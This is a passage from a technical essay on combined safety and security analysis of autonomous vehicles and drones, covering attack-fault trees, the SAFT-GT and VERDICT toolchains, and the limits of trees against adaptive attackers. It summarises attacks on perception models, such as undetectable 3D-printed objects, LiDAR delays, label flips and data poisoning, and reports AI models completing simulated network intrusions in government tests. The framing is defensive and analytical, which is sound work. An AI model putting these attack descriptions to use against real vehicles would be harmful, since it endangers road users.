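One object can also defeat several sensors at once. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cao and colleagues 3D-printed a traffic cone that neither the camera nor the LiDAR detected, and the car drove into it. In the tree, such an object is the shared leaf X, which leaves only the radar as protection. Zhu and colleagues used objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. If X affected all three sensors, {X} would be a minimal cut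 set by itself, and the probability of success would rise from 0.06 to 0.6.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in another survey titled *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception and likewise found that few examined fusion. They also simulated an attack that coordinates an infrared laser with LiDAR spoofing. The attack created false objects that the system accepted with high confidence, so the result is evidence about unwanted braking rather than missed pedestrians. Because the attack requires both signals, an analyst would model them as two attack steps under an AND gate.

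The AND gate depends on late fusion, in which each sensor has its own detector and the software combines the results. In early fusion, the software merges the sensors' data before detecting objects, so there is no separate event "the camera misses the pedestrian" to put under a gate. The fused detector is one learned component with its own error rate, and bad data from one sensor can corrupt its output even if the other sensors work.

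Zhang and colleagues tested BEVFusion, a widely used detector that merges camera and LiDAR data before detecting objects, on recordings of real drives. When they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, the detector missed a vehicle only 10 meters ahead, although nothing hid the vehicle from the camera. This single demonstration doesn't establish a failure rate. Earlier attacks have caused even longer delays, in some cases more than eight seconds. The tree for a car with this kind of fusion needs an extra leaf, "someone delays the LiDAR data", which may form a cut set by itself.

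For late fusion, an analyst can keep the AND gate and drop the assumption of independence. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) does this for faults and cyberattacks with a copula, a function that combines the probabilities of two events into the probability that both occur. With a copula, a fault can make an attack more likely to succeed, and vice versa. If the camera misses a pedestrian with probability 0.005 and the LiDAR with probability 0.01, both miss with probability 0.00005 under independence. Other copulas give anything from 0 to 0.005, so choosing one without data on joint failures replaces one guess with another.

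### Brief and sustained misses

Tracking software keeps a record of an object for a short time after the sensors lose it, so a brief miss usually does no harm. If a miss lasts the full 1.9 seconds, the car does not brake in time. The tree therefore uses leaf M for a brief miss and leaves C1, L1 and R1 for sustained ones, and each run of misses counts as either brief or sustained.

The same distinction applies to attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' graphs, removing an object requires high continuity, while some ways of creating a false one require only medium continuity. An attack that works in fewer than 90 percent of images cannot be rated as having high continuity at first, though tracking can raise its rating later.

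Tracking can greatly change an attack's chance of success. At 20 images per second, 1.9 seconds is about 37 images. Suppose an attack hides the pedestrian in 90 percent of images, independently each time. It hides the pedestrian in all 37 with probability 0.9³⁷, or about 0.02. But tracking software often ignores a single detection because it could be noise. If it needs two detections in a row before it reports a new object, the same attack succeeds with probability 0.72. The tracker thus protects a pedestrian it has already reported, but it can help an attacker keep a new one from being reported.

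An attack that works in 60 percent of images would succeed with probability 0.008 under the same assumptions. If its success depends instead on a condition that stays constant throughout the approach, such as the lighting, the probability is 0.6. The value of 0.6 for X is therefore at the high end if it is a rate per image.

Some brief errors are harmful because of how the tracker responds to them. Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" in the recorded data. The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and, after half a second, discarded the car's original track, including the record of its movements. The new track was too short for the software to predict where the vehicle would go.

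This is the reason for leaf K, and it also means that G's probability depends on the kind of error. A tracker that keeps an object's track through nearly all short gaps may lose it every time the object's label changes, so an analyst should use one probability for G in {M, G} and another in {K, G}. A lost track does not always prevent the car from braking, because the software still detects something in the road.

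Zhang and colleagues point out that many attacks weaken at close range, where an object fills more of the image and reflects more laser pulses. This protects better against false obstacles, which have to appear close to the car to force hard braking, than against hidden pedestrians, because an attack that hides a pedestrian only has to work until the car can no longer stop in time. In one experiment, a physical object went undetected by certain LiDAR systems down to a distance of 5 meters. A car braking as hard as the one in the example needs about 5 meters to stop from 30 kilometers per hour and 14 meters from 50, so at any speed above 30 it could not stop in time if the attack failed only at 5 meters.

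### From a model's error to a collision

Even a sustained error does not always cause a failure of the whole vehicle. Wang and colleagues, whose work Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues summarize, found that existing attacks for hiding objects from a detector failed to affect the vehicle's behavior. The attacks' designers had ignored physical properties such as how hard the car can brake, how fast it can steer and where its sensors are. When Wang and colleagues designed an attack around these properties, the success rate rose by about 70 percent. A low rate of vehicle failures in tests of older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a car is safe from an attacker who has studied it.

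Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues looked for attacks that cause vehicle-level failures. They screened 9,748 search results by publication venue and topic and kept 21 papers. One of these describes SlowTrack, an attack that slows down the camera software by filling its output with false objects. It caused crashes in 95 percent of attempts. But the 21 papers cannot show how often a model's error leads to a vehicle failure, because the review included only papers that reported one.

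The surrounding software can also stop an error. Researchers often test an attack on a simple chain of detection, tracking and prediction models. Zhang and colleagues compared such chains with Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. Apollo smooths the paths of objects and may not predict the movement of nearly stationary ones. One published attack causes prediction software to forecast that a parked car will move. This attack would probably fail in Apollo, because Apollo would make no prediction for the car.

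A more direct way to measure this step is to start with the wrong output and ignore its cause. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) altered what a simulated car's perception software reported to its control software. The car had to cross an intersection without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across its path. They ran 8,695 normal simulations and 9,661 that each had one of six kinds of error.

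Missed objects, blind areas, false objects, delays and a drift in the angle of objects all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift in position brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly raise the odds. An analyst who gives every perception error the same weight in a tree would miss this difference.

This design suits the upper part of an attack-fault tree, because rain, a broken sensor and a laser can all lead to the same missed object. An analyst could run many simulations in which no pedestrian is reported for 1.9 seconds, and use the resulting collision probability for every cut set that produces this output. Nascimento and colleagues simulated cross traffic rather than pedestrians, so that probability cannot be taken from their results.

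A single probability of harm may not be enough, however, because an attacker can choose where the error happens. Zhang and colleagues found that indirect errors, such as a misread sign or a delay, cause harm only in carefully chosen scenes. As an invented example, suppose a missed pedestrian leads to a collision in 20 percent of ordinary encounters, because people often see the car and step back, but in 80 percent of encounters at a dark corner that an attacker has chosen. Cut sets that contain only failures should then use 0.2, while 0.8 is the safer choice for sets that contain only attacks. For a mixed set, the analyst has to ask whether the attacker can still choose the place while waiting for a sensor to fail.

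## Generating trees from system architecture models

The braking car's tree has 17 leaves and 36 minimal cut sets, few enough for one person to check. But its leaf "someone blocks the brake command on the car's internal network" doesn't specify how the attacker does this, which could be through any of dozens of known flaws in the software on that network. The list of flaws changes whenever a supplier updates a library or somebody publishes a new flaw. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, write that building large attack-fault trees for realistic systems by hand is error-prone and infeasible. In their approach, safety engineers build the fault trees and a program adds the attacks.

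A program that generates trees from an architecture model needs a list of the system's components and the data flows between them. It also needs a source of possible attacks, such as a database of known vulnerabilities, and rules for failure propagation, which state what happens to a component's output when its input is wrong or missing.

### How SAFT-GT builds a tree

Pekaric and colleagues designed their toolchain, SAFT-GT, for systems that change their own configuration while they run. Their example is a drone that can break off its mission and fly home. SAFT-GT works in seven steps:

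1. Safety engineers draw a fault tree for each hazard and mark the events that an attacker could also cause. Each mark names a part of the system and the effect an attack must have, such as a high impact on availability.
2. The program reads from the running system which software nodes send messages to which others. It assumes that an attacker who controls a sender can also manipulate the receiver.
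3. Engineers enter which computer each node runs on. The program adds the libraries each node uses, with their exact versions, by checking which files the running processes have open.
4. The program looks up these versions in public databases, where each known flaw has an identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). If it finds no matching product name, it searches the descriptions of the flaws, which produces more false matches.
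5. Each vulnerable library gets a small attack tree, usually an OR gate over its flaws.
6. The program attaches these trees to the marked events in the fault tree, provided that the component and the severity match.
7. It translates the result into a dynamic fault tree, and the model checker Storm calculates the mean time until the hazard occurs.

The sixth step has to connect a broad event with a specific flaw. In the drone's tree, the top event is the drone crashing into a person. One cause is the loss of its control messages, which an attacker can cause by flooding the drone's software with traffic. Pekaric and colleagues wrote reusable fragments for the events in between. In one fragment, attackers can corrupt a computer by corrupting any component on it, so the program creates an attack event for every component.

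One such component, which sends the drone its route, uses version 2.1.1 of a messaging library called Fast DDS. Versions before 2.4.0 have a flaw that lets an attacker flood a target with unwanted traffic by sending a specially crafted packet. The flaw matches because it has a high impact on availability, whereas a flaw that only leaked data would not match.

Updating the library to version 2.4.0 removes this leaf. However, the tree has no defense steps, so a firewall that blocks the packet would not change the result unless an engineer edited the model.

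The translation in the last step also turns a priority AND into a sequential AND, because SAFT-GT represents the priority AND by combining an AND gate with a gate that prevents the inputs from happening out of order. In the radar example, this change gives 0.26 instead of 0.20.

### The drone test

Pekaric and colleagues tried SAFT-GT on a laboratory drone with 21 software nodes. The program found 265 dependencies on other software and 77 known vulnerabilities that could contribute to the hazards. It found 45 of the vulnerabilities by product name and 32 by searching descriptions.

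| Hazard | Nodes in hand-made fault tree | Nodes in generated tree | Time to combine trees | Time to translate and solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 13 | 38 | 10 s | 3.1 s |
| Spying | 11 | 926 | 18 s | 3.0 s |
| Injury | 33 | 1,845 | 22 s | 3.7 s |

The size of the fault tree is a poor predictor of the size of the result. The smallest one grew 84-fold, because growth depends on how many marked events match a vulnerable component. The 1,845 nodes come from only 77 vulnerabilities, so many vulnerabilities probably appear in several places. The translation has to merge these copies because they are shared leaves. It does combine some nodes, since the largest input for Storm had 990.

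Reading the data flows took 5 seconds, finding the dependencies about four and a half minutes, and generating the attack trees about nine minutes. Solving the trees added very little, so a complete run takes about 15 minutes. This is fast enough for a daily check against new vulnerabilities, but too slow for a drone that has to choose a new configuration in flight, unless someone has computed the results for each configuration beforehand.

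Pekaric and colleagues also presented the toolchain to seven researchers in a two-hour workshop. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable, and the other six were neutral. Five were neutral about the relevance of combining attack trees with fault trees. The participants knew more about safety than security and gave their ratings without using the tool.

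One participant doubted the calculated figures because many successful attacks are never recorded in any database. Others pointed out that attackers could target the mechanism that reconfigures the drone, or flip bits in its memory with magnetic beams, which a model of data flows would not show.

### From an exploit score to a rate

Storm needs a rate for each leaf. For known flaws, SAFT-GT takes it from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. If p is the score, the rate is

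λ = −ln(1 − p) / 30 days.

A flaw with a score of 0.1 gets a rate of 0.105/30 = 0.0035 per day, so the mean time until someone exploits it is about 285 days.

The formula treats the score as the probability of exploitation within 30 days, but Pekaric and colleagues define it as the probability of exploitation within 12 months of a flaw's publication. Under their definition, a score of 0.1 would correspond to a mean time to exploitation of nine and a half years. Radical Notion's *What is EPSS?* says the current score, maintained by the security organization FIRST, covers the next 30 days. The formula therefore uses the right period, and their definition is out of date. Pekaric and colleagues also say the score database changes only once a year, but Radical Notion says scores are recalculated daily. A user who refreshed the scores once a year would miss most changes.

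Even with the right period, the score is the chance that someone exploits the flaw somewhere, not the chance that someone exploits it in this drone. The chance for this drone may be far smaller if the flaw is in a widely used library, or larger if somebody has singled out the drone.

Under an OR gate, the rates add. If each of the 77 vulnerabilities had a score of 0.01 and any one of them were enough to cause the hazard, the mean time to the hazard would be 39 days. If the 32 found by searching descriptions were all false matches, the correct figure would be 66 days.

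For reasons like these, Pekaric and colleagues use the mean time only to compare configurations of the same system, not to predict when an accident will happen. But they wrongly state in one place that a lower mean time indicates a safer state. A lower mean time means the hazard occurs sooner, so planning software that followed this statement would choose the worse configuration.

Comparisons are also invalid if the rates have different units. In the paper's printed example, the failure probabilities 0.7 (damaged rotor) and 0.2 (miscalculation) are used unchanged as rates in the translated tree. The attack rates are per second. If the failure rates are too, the drone crashes into someone after about one second on average. A flaw with a score of 0.1 adds only 0.00000004 per second, so no realistic number of vulnerabilities would visibly change the result. The example's numbers are only illustrative,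 but users of the tool have to convert failure probabilities into rates with the same unit as the attack rates.

Comparisons over time are also weak because the mean time falls when someone publishes a flaw that has been in the drone all along. According to the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, frontier AI companies may find vulnerabilities faster than the existing process can handle. At a meeting summarized in the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that rising counts show that people are getting better at finding and documenting flaws. Part of the added risk is real, since attackers can read the database too. Comparing two configurations on the same day avoids most of this problem, although a heavily studied library will still look worse than an obscure one.

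### VERDICT and the cheapest sufficient defense

SAFT-GT needs a running system, whereas VERDICT, a toolchain from GE Aerospace Research, works on a design. *Attack–defense tree-based analysis and optimal defense synthesis for system design* (Meng, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) describes how VERDICT generates attack-defense trees. Engineers model the system in AADL, a standard language for describing architectures. For each component, they state how a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability at an input affects each output. They also set requirements for the whole system's outputs, such as that nobody should be able to tamper with a drone's delivery commands.

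VERDICT starts from the output named in a requirement and works backward through the connections, adding the attacks that apply to each component it reaches. The attacks come from CAPEC, a public catalog of attack patterns, and the defenses come from NIST's catalog of security controls. A pattern such as "identity spoofing" is much broader than a CVE entry, so VERDICT can use it before anyone has chosen a software library.

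Every attack without a defense gets a likelihood of 1. Each defense has a level from 0 to 9 for how rigorously engineers develop it. A defense of level δ lowers the attack's likelihood to 10^(−δ). An attacker's OR gate takes the largest of its inputs' likelihoods, and an attacker's AND gate takes the smallest. If a successful attack would be "hazardous", the limit on its likelihood is 10^(−7).

These values are levels written as powers of ten, so they cannot be compared with failure probabilities. A result of 10⁻⁷ means that every complete attack meets a defense of at least level 7, not that one attack in ten million succeeds.

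The second part of VERDICT looks for the cheapest set of defenses that meets the requirements. Meng and colleagues illustrate this with a toy drone that has a remote control, a main controller and a simpler backup controller. An attacker can steal the remote, or can tamper with the main controller and also impersonate a legitimate user to the backup. The requirement calls for level 5, and the defenses cost the following at that level:

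| Component | Defenses needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | system access control | 10 |
| Backup controller | a design that differs from the main controller's | 20 |
| Main controller | remote attestation, memory protection and secure boot | 10 + 10 + 15 = 35 |

Physical access control for the remote also costs 10, but it is useless by itself because an attacker can bypass it, and only system access control stops the bypass.

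VERDICT turns the tree into a logical formula from the defender's point of view, which reverses the attacker's gates. The attacker can choose between two attacks, so the defender has to stop both. The second attack needs both controllers, so protecting either is enough:

remote protected ∧ (backup protected ∨ main controller protected).

The solver Z3 then finds the lowest total cost that makes the formula true. Here that cost is 10 + 20 = 30, compared with 45 for protecting the main controller instead of the backup.

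VERDICT can give a different answer if the drone already has defenses. In one version, engineers have protected the remote and the main controller to higher levels than necessary, at a cost of 61. VERDICT lowers these levels and reduces the cost to 45. It does not find the solution that costs 30, because in this mode it can weaken or remove existing defenses but not add new ones.

Meng and colleagues also tested VERDICT on a model of a delivery drone with 12 components, where the main requirement called for level 7. The solver answered three questions:

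- Starting from nothing, the cheapest sufficient set of defenses costs 273.
- The defenses already in the model were not sufficient. Adding supply chain security and tamper protection to the mechanism that releases the package solved this for another 14.
- After this addition, physical access control for the satellite navigation receiver was unnecessary, and removing it saved 7.

The tool took a couple of seconds. The test used the default setting, in which a defense's cost is its level, not a price. The total of 273 therefore corresponds to 39 defenses at level 7, and "cheapest" means "fewest". With real prices, the solver might return a different set.

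VERDICT returns only complete solutions, so a manufacturer with a budget of 100 cannot use it to decide which defenses to buy first. Copae and colleagues' Pareto front supports that decision. VERDICT also assumes that defenses have no side effects, so it would never reject an intrusion detector for raising false alarms.

For accidents, VERDICT generates a separate fault tree from the same architecture, with its own failure probabilities and limits. Both trees stay consistent with the design when it changes. But because they are separate, neither contains a mixed cut set. In the braking car, neither tree would include the combination of a dead radar and a laser attack on the camera.

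### A shared format for attack-fault trees

A car maker that wants to generate a tree for a whole vehicle depends on its suppliers for much of the information. The Open Dependability Exchange (ODE) metamodel is meant to make this information exchangeable. A metamodel defines the kinds of elements a model can contain and how they can be linked. ODE already covered system designs, hazards and fault trees, but its trees could not include attacks as nodes.

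*Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel* (Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) proposes six changes to the metamodel. The most important one makes an attack a type of failure, so that it can appear wherever a failure can. Another lets engineers divide an attack into smaller steps. The other four bring the metamodel closer to the car industry's cybersecurity standard. For example, they add threat scenarios with a STRIDE category and treat the damage an attack causes as a type of hazard.

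Grechi and colleagues' example is a car that brakes without reason and gets hit from behind. The front camera can have a blurred image or a fault in its recognition system. An attacker can install false LiDAR software with a USB stick, after forcing a door or cloning the key, or can change the car's central software over the network. The tree has five minimal cut sets, two with only failures and three with only attack steps. No set combines failures with attack steps, partly because the example leaves out how the camera and LiDAR data can be checked against each other.

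Modeling an attack as a type of failure is convenient, but a program that reads only the general "failure" fields could treat attacks as random events in its calculations. The format has separate fields for an attack's cost, time and difficulty, so a program that also reads these can distinguish attacks from random failures.

The later version for component attack fault trees also lets an engineer mark an event as a common cause and list the other events it triggers. A shared power supply could then remain a single event when suppliers combine their trees. Neither version generates trees or calculates anything. Grechi and colleagues applied the component version to headlamps and plan to add it to CHESS, an existing modeling tool.

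### Trained models without vulnerability entries

A generated tree can contain only the attacks listed in its sources. SAFT-GT might find a flaw in the library that runs a car's pedestrian detector, but the entries for that library won't include the fact that a patterned jacket fools the network. If a neural network replaces an older image-processing program with many known flaws, the car could look safer as a result.

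NVIDIA, which sells AI hardware and software, argues that CVE identifiers usually shouldn't be assigned to individual models, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around them. Suppliers have some influence over what receives an identifier because, according to the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*, many of the organizations that assign identifiers are suppliers that do so for their own products.

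Flaws in machine-learning models are also harder to demonstrate in practice. Another engineer can usually reproduce a flaw in ordinary software, such as a crash caused by a particular packet, but Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that a problem in a machine-learning model has to meet a standard of statistical validity. One missed pedestrian is little evidence of a flaw in a detector that normally misses 0.5 percent of them. In a thought experiment, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) explored how vulnerability management would have to change if flaws in algorithms and trained models did get CVE identifiers.

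VERDICT's attack patterns are less tied to particular products, but its defenses still come from a catalog of conventional security controls. A check that rejects malformed input will not stop the jacket attack, because the camera's image of the jacket is valid input.

Engineers can fill part of this gap by hand because SAFT-GT accepts manual attack trees, although one workshop participant saw little advantage in a generator if people have to add unrecorded attacks themselves. This manual work makes more sense if the result is reusable. An engineer could write one fragment for evasion attacks, and the program could attach it to every camera that has a learned detector. The deployment model would then have to list the trained networks and their training data as well as the libraries. If two detectors depended on the same dataset, the program could add data poisoning as a shared leaf.

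Such a leaf also needs a rate, and the formula for exploit scores does not provide one. A laboratory test might show that the jacket works with probability 0.3 per attempt. If someone tries it once every 100 days on average (a guess), the rate is 0.003 per day and the mean time to a successful attack is about 333 days.

### Drafting trees with language models

Pekaric and colleagues suggest using language models to search social networks and underground forums for attacks not yet in the databases. A language model could also draft the parts that people still write by hand, such as the fault trees and the fragments.

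A reviewer should check such a draft by its minimal cut sets, because correct trees can look as different as the two engineers' drawings of the braking car. Suppose a model drafts the small tree for that car and gives the camera and the radar separate power supplies, when they actually share one. The tree would look reasonable, but it would lack the cut set {A}, and the computed probability of the hazard would be 0.0119 instead of 0.0199. To catch this error, the reviewer needs either an expert's tree for the same car or a wiring diagram.

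## Limits of trees for adaptive attackers and learning systems

A tree that passes that kind of review can still be the wrong kind of model. Its links run only from the leaves to the top event, and its leaf values stay fixed until someone edits them. A car, however, reacts to the results of its own actions, its manufacturer retrains its networks, and attackers respond to its defenses.

### Feedback

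When a car steers, its cameras point at a different scene, so each output of the software affects the next input. Suppose a fault moves the car 5 centimeters to one side. After ten control cycles, the deviation is about half a centimeter if each cycle reduces it by 20 percent, but 31 centimeters if each cycle increases it by 20 percent. A static tree represents both cases with the same leaf.

Dynamic fault trees can include some loops. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) gives each block of a system diagram its own fault tree, with leaves for faulty inputs and for a hardware fault. Functional dependencies connect the blocks, so a failed output of one block triggers an input fault in the next, and the chain can lead back to the first block. For example, a wrong position estimate can cause a bad plan, which makes the next estimate worse. But each event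 in the loop has either happened or not, so the model cannot represent whether a deviation dies out or grows.

In *FaultGene* (2026), sensor faults did little harm while a simulated car followed another vehicle, moderate harm in sharp turns and the most harm during overtaking. A single leaf value for "sensor fault" would average over these maneuvers.

According to *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis* (2015), practically all technical systems behave dynamically, so engineers have to judge which static approximations are good enough. A separate tree for each maneuver is probably good enough for a braking decision that takes two seconds. For overtaking, where errors have time to build up, a tree can list the causes, but engineers need a simulation to find their effects.

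### Graded errors

A leaf is only true or false, so it doesn't record whether a detector missed a pedestrian for one image or for fifty. The tree for the whole braking system dealt with this by separating brief misses from those that last 1.9 seconds. *STEAM & MoSAFE* goes further and uses patterns of errors over time as the nodes of a fault tree.

In its example, a car traveling at 54 kilometers per hour brakes gently for a stopped vehicle. The car's approach takes 15 seconds, or 150 images at ten per second. If the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of these images, the misses cannot cause a collision. The tree can also have nodes for severity. If braking stops for less than 2.3 seconds in total, the car hits the vehicle at 19 kilometers per hour at most. It hits the vehicle at more than 37 kilometers per hour only if braking stops for more than 3.5 seconds.

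The limit of 19 images assumes that the detector loses the vehicle at the worst possible moment, which by the example's equations is when the car has slowed to about 9 kilometers per hour and is 8 meters from the vehicle. The car then speeds up again for two seconds and can no longer stop in time. At the start of the approach, the detector could miss the vehicle for almost seven seconds, and hard braking would still prevent a collision.

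The node "19 or more misses" therefore includes many harmless cases. A detector with an independent 10 percent chance of missing each image reaches 19 misses in about 17 percent of approaches, nearly all of them harmless because tracking software fills isolated gaps. So a tree can represent graded errors conservatively, but it may reject a detector that is good enough. Each scenario also needs its own model of how the car moves.

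### Missing branches

A tree's result reflects only the attacks that someone thought to include, so a low result may only mean that the tree lists few attacks. Zero Energy, the harder network in the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) December tests of AI models, shows that careful designers can overlook attacks. AISI analyzed the likely threats to the network in advance. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the project took five months and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found unintended attack paths.

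Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The error makes the result weaker evidence of the model's ability, but the result still illustrates a limit of attack trees, because a tree drawn from the network's design would not have included the error.

A tree is worth drawing because it shows reviewers which attacks the analyst considered, and its defenders can add that every other method also covers only what its users think of. Neither point makes a low computed probability of a successful attack credible. Suppose the listed attacks succeed with probability 0.001 and an unlisted attack works with probability 0.05. The total probability of a successful attack is then about 0.051, and making the listed attacks ten times less likely to succeed lowers it only to about 0.0501.

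Missing attacks matter less when the tree already shows a high risk. Adding an attack can only raise the estimated risk, so an effective attack that takes few resources is a reason to act, unless the tree omits a defense that stops it. Finding no such attack in the tree is weak evidence that the system is secure.

### Attackers who have studied the defense

Engineers often set the value of a defense leaf by testing the defense against existing attacks. In recent evaluations, defenses that had stopped most existing attacks often failed against attackers who knew how the defenses worked.

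An attacker's knowledge of a defense can change whether the defense is worth having. The input detector in the earlier example lowered an attack's success probability from 0.6 to 0.1, which justified its false alarms if there were more than two attacks per 100,000 trips. If an attacker who has studied the detector succeeds with probability 0.4, that threshold rises to five attacks per 100,000 trips.

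An analyst can represent an attacker who learns to evade a detector by adding an attack step, "study the detector", that has its own cost and raises the chance that later steps succeed. But the attacker pays this cost only once. If it costs $10,000 to find a pattern that evades the detector, and the pattern works on every car of that model, an attacker who targets 1,000 cars pays $10 per car. A tree for a single car would make the attack look much more expensive.

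Trees can therefore include adaptive attackers, but the value from an ordinary test does not apply to them. If nobody has tested the defense against an attacker who knows about it, the cautious choice is to use the success probability without the defense, which is 0.6 here. At that value, the detector adds false alarms without reducing the attacker's chance of success.

### Retraining and software updates

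A new camera network changes at least four of the 17 leaves in the braking system's tree: ordinary misses (C1), the altered object (X), brief gaps in detection (M) and mistaken labels (K). The effects of changes to different leaves can also multiply. If the manufacturer retrains the camera and LiDAR networks on the same new data, and each then misses twice as many pedestrians, the probability of the cut set {C1, L1, R1} rises from 5 to 20 per million. A sensitivity analysis that doubles the probability of one leaf at a time would show a rise only to 10 per million.

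The gates usually remain valid, because retraining does not change which sensors the car has or how it combines them. The values are harder to keep current. *Fault Trees from Data* (2019) discusses programs that learn models such as fault trees from records of a system's behavior. These models adapt when the system changes, as long as sensors keep monitoring all components, including new ones.

After every update, the system has to produce a new set of failure-free cases, about 15,000 for a limit of 2 in 10,000. A manufacturer that updates its detector every month would need 500 a day to finish before the next update. A large fleet could collect that many for ordinary misses, but attacks are too rare, so engineers have to repeat their laboratory tests of the altered object and the mistaken labels for each new network. Until they do, the old values describe the car as it was before the update.

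### Attack costs that go out of date

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In December, the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the much harder Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. Constantin reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

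The $168 figure applies to an attack with safeguards off and no active defenders, so it is not the cost of breaking into a guarded company. Safeguards may matter less over time because anyone can run an open-weight model without them. In July, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best models by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it did not predict whether they would match the best models' latest jumps in capability.

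A fall in the cost of one step can change which attack is cheapest. Suppose an attacker can stop a car from braking in two ways. At the roadside, the attacker needs an altered object and a radar jammer. Over the network, the attacker has to break into the manufacturer's systems and then write a command that blocks the brakes. With invented prices, a tenfold fall in the cost of the break-in has this effect:

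| Attack | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside: object + jammer | $200 + $300 = $500 | $200 + $300 = $500 |
| Network: break-in + command | $2,000 + $200 = $2,200 | $200 + $200 = $400 |

The minimum cost of an attack falls by only 20 percent, from $500 to $400, but the best defense changes. Before the drop, a radar that adds $400 to the cost of jamming raises the minimum from $500 to $900. Afterwards, the same radar leaves the minimum at $400, because the attacker uses the network instead of jamming.

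Lowering every attack cost at the same rate would not solve the problem, because the price of a jammer has little to do with AI and models improve more at some tasks than at others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy hacking challenges in one test suite, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On hard challenges the rates were 39 and 17 percent, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

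Forecasts of this progress also go out of date. AISI estimates the length of security tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long human experts take. Its estimate of the time it takes for this length to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The older estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8 over a year, and the newer one implies a factor of 5.9.

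An analyst can still calculate the price at which the cheapest attack changes. In the table, the network attack becomes the cheapest when the break-in costs less than $300. That threshold stays valid as long as the other prices do, so someone can monitor the price of the break-in against it. Soltani and colleagues mention a query language for attack trees that can check whether an attack's cost stays within a given limit, which could automate the comparison. Aging costs are therefore more a maintenance problem than a flaw in the model, but a published tree with undated prices is of little use after a year.

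### Regenerating the tree while the system runs

Rebuilding a tree with a program such as SAFT-GT keeps the tree's components and known flaws up to date, but it does not add attacks that no one has recorded or error rates for retrained networks.

In *Towards Model Co-Evolution Across Self-Adaptation Steps for Combined Safety and Security Analysis* (2022), Witte, Groner and colleagues add that a system can be vulnerable while it is changing. Their example is a drone that switches from Wi-Fi to a longer-range radio when the signal weakens, flies back toward its control station and then returns to Wi-Fi. They write each step as a rule that changes the system model, so a program can generate an attack-fault tree for every intermediate state as well as for the states before and after the change.

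Solving a separate tree for each system state can take too long. Ten changes that can happen in any order produce 1,024 possible states. SAFT-GT took about 26 seconds to combine and solve the tree for its largest hazard, so 1,024 such trees would take more than seven hours. If the changes always happen in the same order, there are only 11 states, and their trees would take about five minutes.

People still have to write the fault trees and the rules for each step. They also lose some clarity, because no one can read hundreds of large trees after each update. Reviewers would need a list of the cut sets added or removed since the last version.

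### Games between attacker and defender

A game gives both sides choices and calculates how each should respond to the other. In the earlier choice between retraining the network and shielding the camera, the attacker succeeds with these probabilities:

| Defense | Attacker uses jacket | Attacker uses laser |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Shielded camera | 0.3 | 0.05 |

If every car has the same defense and the attacker knows which, retraining the network is better than shielding the camera and leaves a risk of 0.2. But the manufacturer could retrain the network in 62.5 percent of its cars, chosen at random, and shield the camera in the rest. If attackers cannot tell the cars apart, the jacket and the laser each succeed with probability 0.144. An analyst comparing one tree per defense would not find this mixture.

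The gain depends on what the attacker can see. If the shield is visible from the street, attackers use the laser on retrained cars and the jacket on shielded ones. Their average success probability is then 0.24, which is worse for the defender than retraining every car. An analyst therefore needs reliable information about what attackers know and want, as well as the success probabilities.

Stoelinga and colleagues proposed a game that develops over time and includes chance events, so that it could cover accidental failures. With 20 attack steps and 10 defenses, each either done or not done, such a game has about a billion states, even without a clock. Its solution is a plan that covers every state, which is much harder to check than a list of cut sets.

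Game-theoretic models are most useful for a few expensive choices about defenses whose effects engineers have measured. They do not help with attacks that are missing from the attacker's list of moves.

### Search by simulation

Engineers can also use a program to search for accidents in a simulated car. *AST-SafeSec* (2023) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. The program searches for the most likely ways an attacker can cause an incident through the sensor data, both when the system is working normally and when something has already failed. In a test with an automated vehicle, it found an incident caused by an attack combined with random faults, and the most likely path to it.

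The method builds on adaptive stress testing. At each moment the program chooses a disturbance, such as an error in a measured distance, and the simulator calculates how the car responds. The program gets a higher reward when the car crashes and when the disturbances leading to the crash are likely. For example, two small independent errors with probability 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.01. If they cause a crash, the reward is higher than for a crash caused by a single large error with probability 0.001.

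Such a search directly handles feedback and graded errors, because the car moves and each disturbance can have any size and duration. It can also find combinations of disturbances that no analyst listed, but only of the kinds the engineers allowed.

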